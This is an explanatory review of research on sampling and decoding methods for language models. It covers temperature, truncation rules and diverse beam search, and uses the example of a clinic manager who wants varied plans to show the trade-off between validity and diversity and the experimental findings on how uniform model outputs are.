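Better settings clearly help. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the best possible settings could achieve in 14 language models, and argues that the main obstacle is the models' probabilities rather than the sampling rules.

They start with a prompt x and the set V of all valid responses to it. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to valid responses:

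$$\text{Val}(p)=\sum_{y\in V}p(y\mid x).$$

Diversity takes only the valid responses, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and compares their effective number with the number that exist:

$$\text{Div}(p)=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the rescaled distribution, H is its entropy, and |V| is the number of valid responses. The numerator is calculated in the same way as the effective number of approaches, but over whole responses. Both measures reach their maximum of 1 when a model chooses uniformly among all valid responses.

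If the clinic's three sensible first tokens were complete responses, raising the temperature without truncation would have this effect:

| Temperature | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that all valid responses are equally desirable. This assumption is reasonable for random numbers but awkward for plans, because every rewording counts as another response. If plan A has a million acceptable wordings and plan C has a thousand, a perfectly diverse model would write plan A a thousand times as often as plan C.

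They trace the trade-off between validity and diversity to failures of order calibration and shape calibration. A model has order calibration if, at each step, every valid token (one that can still lead to a valid response) is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses it can still lead to. The clinic's first-token probabilities are in the right order, since all three sensible tokens are more probable than the nonsense, but they have the wrong shape unless plan A has 45 times as many wordings as plan C. A plainer case of bad shape is GPT-5.5, which nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeatedly asked it to name a random city.

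To test whether higher-ranked tokens lead to better stories, the researchers had Qwen3.5-35B write short stories beginning with "In". They forced each candidate for the next token in turn, let the model finish the story greedily, and had another copy of the model judge the result. The top-ranked token gave a good story beginning "In 2045". The 208th gave "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which the judge marked down. But the 507th gave a good story beginning "Inebriated by the scent of rain", and so did the 10,002nd ("In Eco-Station 42") and the 35,007th ("In Darth Vader's castle"). Any cutoff that keeps these stories also keeps many bad ones.

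The judge agreed with human labels only 81% of the time. Random labelling errors would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed, so the true overlap is probably smaller than measured, but such errors cannot explain good stories at rank 35,007.

### A limit on cutoffs

The first theorem covers every rule that ranks the tokens at each step and keeps those above a cutoff, even if it changes from step to step. These rules include top-k, top-p, min-p and the two newer rules. At each step, precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid continuations that the rule still allows. For whole responses, precision is the chance of producing a valid one, and recall is the share of valid responses that the rule can still produce.

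The theorem assumes that at least m steps are hard. At a hard step, any cutoff that keeps precision high must give up a fixed fraction of the valid continuations. In symbols, if the average precision at the step is at least $e^{-\eta}$, then the average recall is at most $e^{-\rho}$, where η and ρ are fixed positive numbers. Under this assumption, any cutoff rule that produces valid responses with probability at least 1 − δ satisfies

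$$\text{Recall}\le\exp\left(-\rho\,\max\left(0,\;m-\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right).$$

In the proof, precision for a whole response is the product of the average precision at each step, so only a few steps can have low precision before the total falls below 1 − δ. All the other hard steps must lose recall instead, and those losses multiply too.

Suppose a plan has 20 hard steps. At each one, a cutoff must either let invalid tokens make up more than 5% of what it keeps or lose half the valid continuations. If 80% of the plans have to be valid, at most four steps can have precision below 95%, because $0.95^5$ is 0.77. At least 16 steps must therefore lose half the valid continuations, so the model can produce at most one in 65,536 of the valid plans.

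Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for hard steps by following continuations three tokens deep in ten open-ended tasks. Even the best cutoffs faced a trade-off between precision and recall that worsened with depth. Larger models did only slightly better. At 80% precision, recall was low and did not rise steadily with model size.

One reason the theorem is less discouraging for someone who wants plans is that it assumes the decoder draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps, whereas real decoders weight them by probability. For the clinic's first token, top-k with k = 40 keeps only 3 sensible tokens, a precision of 7.5%, but at T = 1 it would draw a nonsensical one only about four times in a million. The theorem therefore overstates the harm of a loose cutoff except at very high temperatures.

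Recall also counts responses rather than approaches, so a cutoff could lose nearly every valid response and still leave some wording of every approach. If top-p removes "For", the model might still reach plan C through "Over the next month, run both systems". The loss matters most when an approach has few likely openings, as rare approaches often do.

### A limit on temperature

The second theorem concerns temperature without truncation. Its assumptions are strict:

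- Every valid response has the same length, and the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position, not on the earlier tokens.
- At each step, the valid tokens all rank above the invalid ones, so order calibration is perfect.
- Probabilities fall geometrically with rank, meaning that each token has a fixed fraction q of the probability of the one above it. That fraction is $e^{-\lambda/T}$, where λ sets how steeply the list falls, and both may differ between positions.

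Let m be the number of positions with at least two valid tokens. Then for any temperature,

$$\text{Val}(p)\ge 1-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{Div}(p)\le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)},$$

where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0. When nearly every response has to be valid, each position with a real choice roughly halves the maximum diversity.

The simplest case, with two valid tokens per position, shows why. The invalid tokens together have probability q². If 99% of responses must be valid, q² can be at most 0.01 at every position, so q is at most 0.1. The second valid token is then at most a tenth as likely as the first, and the effective number of choices is at most 1.36 out of 2. Over ten such positions, diversity is at most $(1.36/2)^{10}$, or about 2%, of its maximum.

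This conclusion depends heavily on the geometric assumption, which rules out any gap between the last valid token and the first invalid one. Without a gap, a temperature that evens out the valid tokens must also make the invalid ones more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the assumption as a convenient approximation. They found that real distributions begin with a steep, roughly geometric stretch and then fall much more slowly. The clinic's first token does have a gap, since "For" is 200,000 times as likely as any nonsense token. Min-p can place its cutoff inside that gap, and a high temperature then evens out the three plans without adding nonsense.

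### Random digits and US states

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested these ideas without a judge by using tasks where they could list every valid answer. One prompt asks for a few random digits from 0 to 9. With three digits, there are 1,000 equally good answers, and the researchers could compute the model's probability for each one at any temperature. They compared sequences of two, three and four digits using Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Longer sequences lost more diversity for the same validity, as the second theorem predicts. The trade-off was even sharper when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

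Another prompt asked for a random US state. A few states received most of the probability. As the temperature rose, invalid answers gained a substantial share of it before the states became equally likely.

The researchers then tried many combinations of temperature and truncation settings. For comparison, they built an ideal cutoff that always keeps the right number of tokens. If seven tokens are valid at a step, it keeps the top seven, without any information about which seven are valid. With Llama-3.1-8B on the US states, the ideal cutoff reached a perfect score on both validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and top-k, top-p and min-p fell short only because they kept too many or too few tokens.

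When the models had to generate digits whose sum met a condition, even the ideal cutoff fell short in all four model families tested, so the problem was how the models ranked tokens. Writing a plan is more like this task than like naming a state, because each step limits which later steps make sense. A better cutoff rule may therefore help less with plans than with simple lists.

### Filtering by validity instead of rank

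If valid tokens are scattered down the list, a filter could in principle pick them out individually. Banayeeanzade and colleagues simulated such a filter for open-ended writing. For the first two tokens of each response, it allowed only tokens that the judge had labelled valid, however low they ranked. The model then continued normally. They compared this filter with the usual rules, at the settings that gave the most varied output while keeping validity at 0.8 or higher.

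| Method | Average distance between embeddings (higher is more varied) | Word overlap (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Changing only two tokens produced the most varied set on both measures, although its lead over top-k in word overlap is tiny compared with the spread of the results. The filtering method also drew uniformly from about a thousand valid first tokens, so some of the gain probably came from the flatter draw and not from better filtering. Lee and colleagues found these kinds of measure unreliable for telling approaches apart. The result shows that useful openings exist far down the list of tokens, but not whether they lead to different ideas.

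The filter is a tool for analysis that a clinic could not use, because the model must finish and judge a response for every candidate token. Methods that need less computation might achieve part of the effect. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses a known limit on what a model's output layer can represent to prove that certain tokens are acceptable, without relying on a probability threshold. The first theorem applies only to rules that keep the highest-ranked tokens, so it does not limit methods that select tokens in another way or change the ranking by penalising overlap with earlier answers.

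The theorems also require most responses to be valid before anyone checks them. Someone who can easily discard broken plans can accept a smaller share of valid ones. At T = 1.35 without truncation, 22% of the clinic's first tokens would be nonsense, but ten samples would have a 32% chance of including plan C's opening, up from 18%. The thousand tokens after the first would still need a lower temperature or a cutoff.

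In this research, a response is valid if it is grammatical and relevant, or if it belongs to a known list. A fluent plan for an overnight switch counts as valid even if it fails when the exported file is incomplete. A model could therefore score well on both measures without ever writing plan C.

Both theorems assume a fixed prompt. If the manager adds "the exported file may be incomplete", the model computes new probabilities for every token, and the opening of plan C might move from third place to first. Changing the temperature cannot do this, because it never changes the order in which tokens are ranked.

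## What raising the temperature did in experiments

The clinic example assumed exact probabilities for plans A, B and C. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, so researchers sample many answers at different temperatures and compare them. Most have studied stories, metaphors, exam questions or open conversation, and few have studied plans. Their results still show how far extra randomness leads to new ideas, and how much that finding depends on how they measure variety.

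### Stories and exam questions

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the common idea that temperature controls a language model's creativity. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "Write a story." and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2, sampling only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step. They then compared each story with the one that greedy decoding produces, which served as the model's default answer.

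Stories written at T = 2 were not much further from the greedy story in embedding space than stories written at lower temperatures, and the ranges of distances overlapped heavily. The stories in a small batch were, however, more spread out at a high temperature. Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature makes variety more likely in a limited number of samples, but does not give access to a larger part of what the model can write.

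The same is true in the clinic example. If no nonsense tokens appear, ten samples at T = 1.5 are about as likely to include plan C as 32 samples at T = 1. A higher temperature therefore reduces the number of samples needed, as long as the samples remain usable.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also asked 36 people to rate 31 stories on five-point scales. Each one-unit rise in temperature added about 0.3 points of novelty, so going from 0 to 2 would add about 0.6. Each one-unit rise also made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow. The raters often disagreed about novelty, and the experiment covers only one prompt and one old model. The raters judged how much each story differed from the greedy one, so a set of stories could score well even if they all differed from it in the same way.

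Renze and Guven (2024) measured correctness instead in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, law and medicine, with ten attempts per question. On 1,000 questions, GPT-3.5's average accuracy did not change significantly between T = 0 and T = 1 (p = 0.403, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time). A 100-question exam gave the same result for all nine models. GPT-3.5's wording became more varied over the whole temperature range, but above T = 1 its text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about T = 1.6.

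Changing the temperature can matter to someone who wants several answers even when average accuracy barely changes. Renze and Guven found significant differences between temperatures in two of the ten question sets, which they traced to the model's tendency at T = 0 to get a question either right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. At higher temperatures, the results for individual questions were more mixed, while the average stayed about the same.

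Suppose that at T = 0 a model always solves one problem and never solves another. At T = 1, it solves the first problem 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50% at both temperatures, but ten attempts at the second problem now have an 89% chance of including a correct answer, up from zero. Renze and Guven recommend T = 0 for problem solving, which is reasonable for a single answer but not for a set.

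### Fifty answers to one request

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9.

The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between the answers' embeddings. Texts with nearly the same meaning should score close to 1. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

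Jiang and colleagues repeated the test at T = 2, using min-p with a fraction of 0.1 to keep the text coherent. The share above 0.8 fell to 61.2%, and 81% were still above 0.7. They took this as evidence that models repeat themselves even with a sampling method designed for variety. Because they changed both the temperature and the truncation rule, the test cannot separate the two effects.

Using a different model did not seem to help much either. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

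### How similar two different ideas look

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but their embeddings are still close because both are short English metaphors about time.

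Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas in two ways. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each and assign every answer to one core idea. For 50 requests, they used an algorithm that groups answers by their embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
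| Same request, different embedding groups | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas, T = 2 with min-p (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. But the answers in the last row still exceed 0.8 in similarity 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as answers with different ideas, so some repetition remains. This ratio is approximate because Jiang and colleagues call their percentages shares of response pairs, while the caption of the chart behind them refers to the average for each request.

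The same comparison weakens the evidence that different models share ideas. The average similarity between their outputs ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the similarity between two different ideas from the same request.

Direct counts of ideas still show a strong favourite. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 times each at T = 1, and used Claude Fable 5 to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers on other topics may vary more.

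Some models answered with a list of several metaphors, and these lists contained most of the rare ideas. Of the 37 comparisons collected, 26 appeared only in such lists. Similarly, a model may list a plan that it would almost never choose when asked for just one, which is a reason to ask for a list of approaches first.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the conclusion that developers must solve the problem through training. They quote an earlier wording of *Artificial Hivemind*, which called for "more generalizable solutions" at the training level. In the current, more guarded text, Jiang and colleagues call decoding methods "an important part of the solution" and training another part, because users should not have to find the right settings themselves. They also say that the randomly paired answers are a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

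Neither group compared the models with people. If most people also compare time to a river, a model that does so may accurately reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Whether min-p adds variety

The test at T = 2 is evidence about sampling in general only if min-p increases variety. Min-p cannot do this at a fixed temperature, because removing the least likely tokens makes the next token more predictable.

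In the clinic example, min-p lowers the effective number of opening tokens at T = 1 from 1.46 to 1.33 by removing plan C. At T = 2, min-p keeps all three plans and the effective number is 2.26. The gain comes entirely from the higher temperature, which min-p makes usable.

However, readers may not notice any gain. Nguyen and colleagues had people rate the quality and diversity of min-p's output, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch later reanalysed the ratings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary of the dispute, the original analysis left out a third of the scores and used unsound statistical tests. With all the scores included, min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. A second round of ratings, with a different task, also showed no advantage.

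Ding and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that min-p may still help keep text coherent at high temperatures, so it is a reasonable safeguard when raising the temperature. But greater coherence is not evidence that the answers contain more ideas.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether different prompts would increase variety with the sampling settings unchanged. They wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose something else. The 15 models answered every version 50 times for each of the 12 topics.

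The embeddings became much more spread out. With the poet prompt, the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But when Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The share of answers that Claude could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may have contained new ideas, and others may just have been obscure. Judged by the embeddings alone, variety would have appeared to triple.

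### More words and less meaning

The gap between wording and meaning was even wider when models talked to each other at very high temperatures. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, put three copies of a model in a conversation with no topic or task. They tested four models at T = 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2, running three conversations of 200 rounds for each model at each temperature.

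They measured how far a conversation moved from its start by comparing the embedding of each ten-round block with that of the first block. They also measured the distance between separate conversations.

| Model | Growth in vocabulary from T = 0 to T = 2 | Distance from the start, T = 0 → T = 2 | Distance between conversations, T = 0 → T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36-fold | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
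| GPT-4-mini | 21-fold | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

The conversations generally moved furthest at the middle temperatures. At T = 2, they often contained fragments of code and unrelated words from several languages. Kong and colleagues suggest that once a conversation becomes incoherent, later replies cannot develop a distinct line of thought. The measure may add to the effect, since different stretches of gibberish can have similar embeddings.

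Separate conversations differed even at T = 0, where the model makes no random choices. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants' names and identifiers, which the program assigned differently in each run. For Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, conversations differed more at T = 0 than at some higher temperatures. Small changes to the prompt can therefore lead a model to produce a different conversation even without random sampling.

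In an aimless conversation, unlike in a plan, the models keep responding to their own earlier output for hundreds of rounds, so the best temperature may differ between the two. But the results clearly show that vocabulary is a poor basis for choosing a temperature, because T = 2 was by far the best setting by that measure.

### Thinking in another language

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed the language of that reasoning. They started it with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into one of 14 other languages, and the model continued in that language. They then inserted an instruction to give the final answer in English so that they could compare all the answers directly.

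In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times at T = 0.6, and a small classifier grouped answers that served the same purpose. The model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers per question when it reasoned in English, 6.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew, and 6.6 when it used a different language for each of the 15 samples.

A higher temperature also increased the number of distinct answers, in English and in the other languages. But English reasoning needed T = 2 to match the number of distinct answers that mixing languages produced at T = 1. This comparison measures only distinctness. A classifier may count a garbled answer as a new one, which would inflate the count at the higher temperature.

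At T = 0.6, reasoning in languages other than English lowered answer quality only slightly. A model judge gave Qwen3-8B's answers an average of 95.8 out of 100, compared with 96.8 for reasoning in English.

Xu and Zhang also used multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge and values, and scored how evenly each model's answers were spread across the options or the countries they represented. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 changed the three Qwen models' scores by between −1.0 and +3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Mixing languages added 7.1 to 19.0 points. Across all the models tested, mixing languages gave the most varied answers in seven of the eight comparisons, and asking directly for novel answers did so in the other.

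Unlike changing the temperature, switching to a new language or a new prompt can change the order in which the model ranks tokens. It is unclear whether the method would find plan C, because the clinic's choice of plan has little to do with culture and nobody tested whether the extra answers would succeed where the usual one failed.

### Sampling settings compared with training

Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a family of open models, on 15 tasks ranging from code to story writing. The developers of Olmo 3 had released a copy of the models after each stage of training. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt and measured variety in several ways.

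One study ran the base model at T = 1 with top-p of 0.7 and at T = 0.6 with top-p of 0.95 to check that its sampling settings were not distorting the results. Moving from the first setting to the second reduced variety in wording by 18%, the average distance between embeddings by 11%, and a measure of logical disagreement between answers by only 3%.

Instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, had a much larger effect. In the version of Olmo that reasons before answering, it cut the distance between embeddings by 62%. The training examples came from only two other models, which may explain the large loss. In a second version, tuned on examples from more sources, instruction tuning removed 38% of the distance, and preference alignment then removed another 23% of the original distance. The two finished models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety.

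The lower temperature came with a looser top-p, which would partly offset it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature. It also covered only the base model, and a finished model might respond differently. Still, a setting that changes variety by about a tenth is unlikely to restore nearly two thirds of it.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the reasoning model answer without reasoning first, but its answers were about as uniform as before. Its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by about 30 on geometry.

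The loss matters when someone uses several answers to the same question to correct a wrong one. On the school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the reasoning model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The reasoning model had less room to improve, and its answers were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered the reasoning model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%, because the model was more likely to give the misconception and mostly repeated it when asked again.

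The experiments by Karouzos and colleagues support the conclusion that temperature by itself recovers little of the lost variety. They conclude more broadly that the loss can't be fixed at the sampling stage alone, but they tested only one change of settings and the removal of reasoning. Xu and Zhang got more distinct answers from unchanged models by changing the language the models reasoned in.

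### Choosing a temperature

A temperature at or near 0 suits someone who wants one plan they can reproduce. For a set of plans, the developer's recommended setting is a sensible place to start. A temperature above 1 is worth trying only with a cutoff such as min-p, applied after the temperature.

The best value depends on the model and the task, so a small trial is more useful than a general rule. The clinic's manager could:

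1. Generate 20 plans at each of three temperatures, such as 0.7, 1 and 1.3, without changing anything else.
2. Shuffle the plans and hide the temperatures.
3. Discard the plans that are incoherent or incomplete.
4. Sort the rest by approach, and compare equal numbers of usable plans from each temperature.

The last step matters because a high temperature may leave fewer usable plans. Suppose all 20 plans at T = 1 are usable, and 17 follow approach A, two follow B and one follows C. At T = 1.3, only 14 are usable, with ten following A, two B and two C. Both sets contain three approaches, but by the formula that Lee and colleagues used, a random 14 of the 20 plans from T = 1 would contain 2.6 on average. This slightly favours T = 1.3, though one plan more or less could reverse the result. If the difference is this small, the lower temperature is safer, and the manager can draw more samples,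 since 20 can easily miss a rare approach.

Not every model lets the user set the temperature. Anyone who runs an open model can set it, even for models that reason before answering. Xu and Zhang, for example, varied Qwen3-8B's temperature from 0.2 to 2. The provider of a hosted model decides whether users can change the temperature and within what range. Renze and Guven could study only models whose providers offered the setting, and they note that OpenAI's range went from 0–1 for GPT-3.5 to 0–2 for GPT-4, with a different default. Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together, so Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for Claude.

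The rules can change between versions, so the best source is the documentation for the exact model, especially for hosted reasoning models. If a short paragraph varies as much over ten attempts at T = 0 as at T = 1, the service is probably ignoring the setting. If a provider lets users set the temperature only with reasoning turned off, the Olmo results suggest that doing so could reduce accuracy a lot and add little variety.

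If the trial produces 20 versions of plan A at every temperature tried, raising it further is unlikely to help, and the manager would do better to change the request. At any temperature, the model writes the twentieth plan without seeing the other nineteen, so nothing keeps it from repeating an approach it has already used.

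## Diverse beam search and other decoders that penalise overlap

Some decoders try to reduce overlap between plans by generating them in parallel, one token at a time, and lowering the score of any token that was just added to another plan. Most of them modify beam search, a method for finding texts to which the model assigns high probability.

### Ordinary beam search

Greedy decoding can miss a text that starts with a slightly less likely word and continues with much more likely ones. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished texts, called beams. With a beam width of B, each step goes like this:

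1. Extend each of the B texts with every possible next token.
2. Score each extended text by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities, which ranks texts by their total probability.
3. Keep the B texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.

According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search works well for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, and less well for dialogue and stories.

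The finished beams are usually near-copies. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) notes that they often differ only in punctuation or word endings. To see why in the clinic example, suppose the beam width is 3, the first token determines the approach with the same probabilities as before, and each plan then involves two choices between wordings, each split 70% to 30%.

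| Stage | The three most probable texts |
|---|---|
| After the first token | A (0.90), B (0.08), C (0.02) |
| After one choice of wording | A (0.63), A (0.27), B (0.056) |
| After two choices of wording | A (0.44), A (0.19), A (0.19) |

Plan C disappears after one choice and plan B after two, leaving three wordings of the overnight switch. A wider beam only delays this. After 20 such choices, 211 versions of plan A would be more probable than the best version of plan B.

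### Dividing the beams into groups

*Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) splits the B beams into G groups, which take turns at each position in the text. The first group takes an ordinary beam search step. Each later group does the same, but with lower scores for tokens that earlier groups have chosen at that position.

Group g keeps the candidate texts y with the highest values of

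$$\ln p(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{h<g}\Delta(y,Y^h),$$

where x is the prompt, $Y^h$ is the set of texts that group h now holds, and Δ measures how much y differs from them. In the simplest version, called the Hamming penalty, Δ is minus the number of texts in $Y^h$ whose newest token is the same as y's. A token that three earlier beams have just chosen therefore loses 3λ.

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, all the groups produce the same output. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks, while very high values produced ungrammatical text. They got the best results with one beam per group.

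Because the scores are logarithms, subtracting λ is the same as dividing a probability by $e^\lambda$. With λ = 0.8, each earlier use of a token divides its probability by about 2.2.

### The penalty applied to the clinic's plans

Suppose there are eight groups of one beam each and λ is 0.8. Plan A starts with the token "Over", plan B with "Starting" and plan C with "For". The table shows each token's score after the penalty.

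| Group | "Over" | "Starting" | "For" | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −2.53 | −3.91 | A |
| 2 | −0.91 | −2.53 | −3.91 | A |
| 3 | −1.71 | −2.53 | −3.91 | A |
| 4 | −2.51 | −2.53 | −3.91 | A |
| 5 | −3.31 | −2.53 | −3.91 | B |
| 6 | −3.31 | −3.33 | −3.91 | A |
| 7 | −4.11 | −3.33 | −3.91 | B |
| 8 | −4.11 | −4.13 | −3.91 | C |

The eighth group starts plan C, and would do so on every run because nothing here is random. Eight ordinary samples at T = 1 would have only a 15% chance of including plan C. With three groups, λ would have to be above 3.8 to reach it. A penalty that strong would also apply to every later word, and could make a group use a word 45 times less likely than the one it would otherwise choose.

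At a later position, groups 1 and 2 have both written "Over the weekend, staff will", and the next word is "transfer" with probability 0.60 or "move" with probability 0.35. Group 1 chooses "transfer". For group 2, the penalty lowers the score of "transfer" from −0.51 to −1.31, below the −1.05 of "move", so group 2 writes "move" and the two plans now differ by a synonym.

A penalty from one earlier group was enough to change the word, but changing the approach took penalties from four. The penalty has the most effect where the second choice is nearly as likely as the first, and in most texts these close choices are between different wordings.

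The Hamming penalty also compares only tokens at the same position. If one group begins with "Here is the plan." and then writes "Over the weekend", its "Over" comes several positions late and escapes the penalty. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that small shifts like this can get around it. They tried three alternatives:

- One penalises repeated word sequences wherever they occur.
- One fades as two texts accumulate differences. In a plan with a long introduction, it could have mostly worn off before the text reaches the approach.
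- One uses word embeddings to penalise synonyms as well, which would discourage "move" after "transfer".

The plain Hamming penalty still gave the best captions.

### Results from captioning and translation

The original experiments used small recurrent networks, each trained for one task, and the outputs were usually single sentences. Vijayakumar and colleagues generated 20 outputs per input and scored the best of them against human-written references. They also counted distinct four-word sequences relative to the amount of text.

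| Task | Best of 20, beam search → diverse beam search | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for images (COCO) | 27.3 → 28.1 | 5.7 → 13.4 |
| Questions about images | 26.7 → 27.9 | 5.2 → 12.2 |
| English–French translation | 18.4 → 18.8 | 3.2 → 5.5 |

Diverse beam search increased the variety of wording by 70% to 140%, while the best output improved by less than 5%. People preferred its captions to those from ordinary beam search about half the time for simple images, such as a close-up of a cat, and 83% of the time for images with many objects. If the same pattern holds for planning, the method should help most with tasks that have several natural solutions.

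### Other ways to keep beams apart

Li and colleagues rank the continuations of each unfinished text and subtract γ from the score of the first, 2γ from the second, and so on, without comparing words. This favours the best continuation of a weaker text over the second-best continuation of a stronger one. In the earlier example with three beams, γ = 1 would still leave only versions of plan A after two choices of wording, but γ = 3 would keep one version each of A, B and C. The method preserves existing differences, which is useful if a plan's approach depends on its first few words.

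In their test on film dialogue, a second scoring step picked one reply from the beams. The rank penalty raised the average score of the chosen reply by 9% for short replies and 44% for long ones. Without the penalty, the beams for long replies were almost identical, so there was little to choose between. All the scores were very low, however, because the test compared each output with only one reply, and a line of dialogue has many good ones.

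Diverse beam search can also return exact duplicates. Meister, Forster and Cotterell (2021), in *Determinantal Beam Search*, print an example in which four of its five translations read "But telling the truth is not a crime." Their own method chooses all the beams at each step together instead of group by group. It builds a matrix from the candidates' probabilities and similarities, and looks for the set with the largest determinant. For two candidates with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and similarity s, the determinant is

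$$(p_1+w)(p_2+w)-w^2s^2,$$

where w is the weight on variety. Suppose w = 1 and the choice is between pairing the best version of plan A (0.63) with its second version (0.27) or with plan B (0.056). If the two versions of A have a similarity of 0.9, and A and B have a similarity of 0.3, the determinants are 1.26 and 1.63, so the method keeps A and B. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so Meister and colleagues use an approximation. In translation, their sets had slightly more varied wording than those from diverse beam search at similar quality. They measured similarity by shared word sequences, though, so a synonym still counts as a difference.

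*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) introduces a way to sample from a model without drawing the same text twice. It adds random noise to the log-probability of every complete text and keeps the k texts with the highest totals. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this is the same as drawing k texts without replacement. A beam search finds these k texts without listing every possible text. The method excludes only exact copies, so if plan A has a million acceptable wordings, removing the ones already drawn hardly changes the chance of getting plan C.

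### Tests on current language models

Few researchers have tested these decoders on modern models, and none have tested them on plans. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares them on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, using ten continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts. Higher numbers are better in every column. The first column shows how probable the text was under the model, and the second shows how far apart the continuations' embeddings were.

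| Decoder | Log-probability | Variety of embeddings | Share of word pairs that were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search, ten groups, λ = 1 | −15.0 | −15.1 | 0.58 |
| Determinantal beam search, w = 1 | −161.8 | −5.2 | 0.87 |
| Plain sampling, T = 0.6 | −39.6 | −8.4 | 0.83 |

Diverse beam search gave less variety than plain sampling at a low temperature, even in word pairs. This is likely because each group still follows the most probable path wherever the penalty is too weak to divert it. Determinantal beam search produced varied text, but only by choosing continuations to which the model assigned extremely low probability.

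Stochastic beam search did better on school mathematics. At least one of ten solutions was correct for 93.8% of problems, compared with 92.5% for plain sampling, and each set of ten contained on average 2.9 different final answers instead of 1.5. The additional answers were wrong, because each problem has only one right answer.

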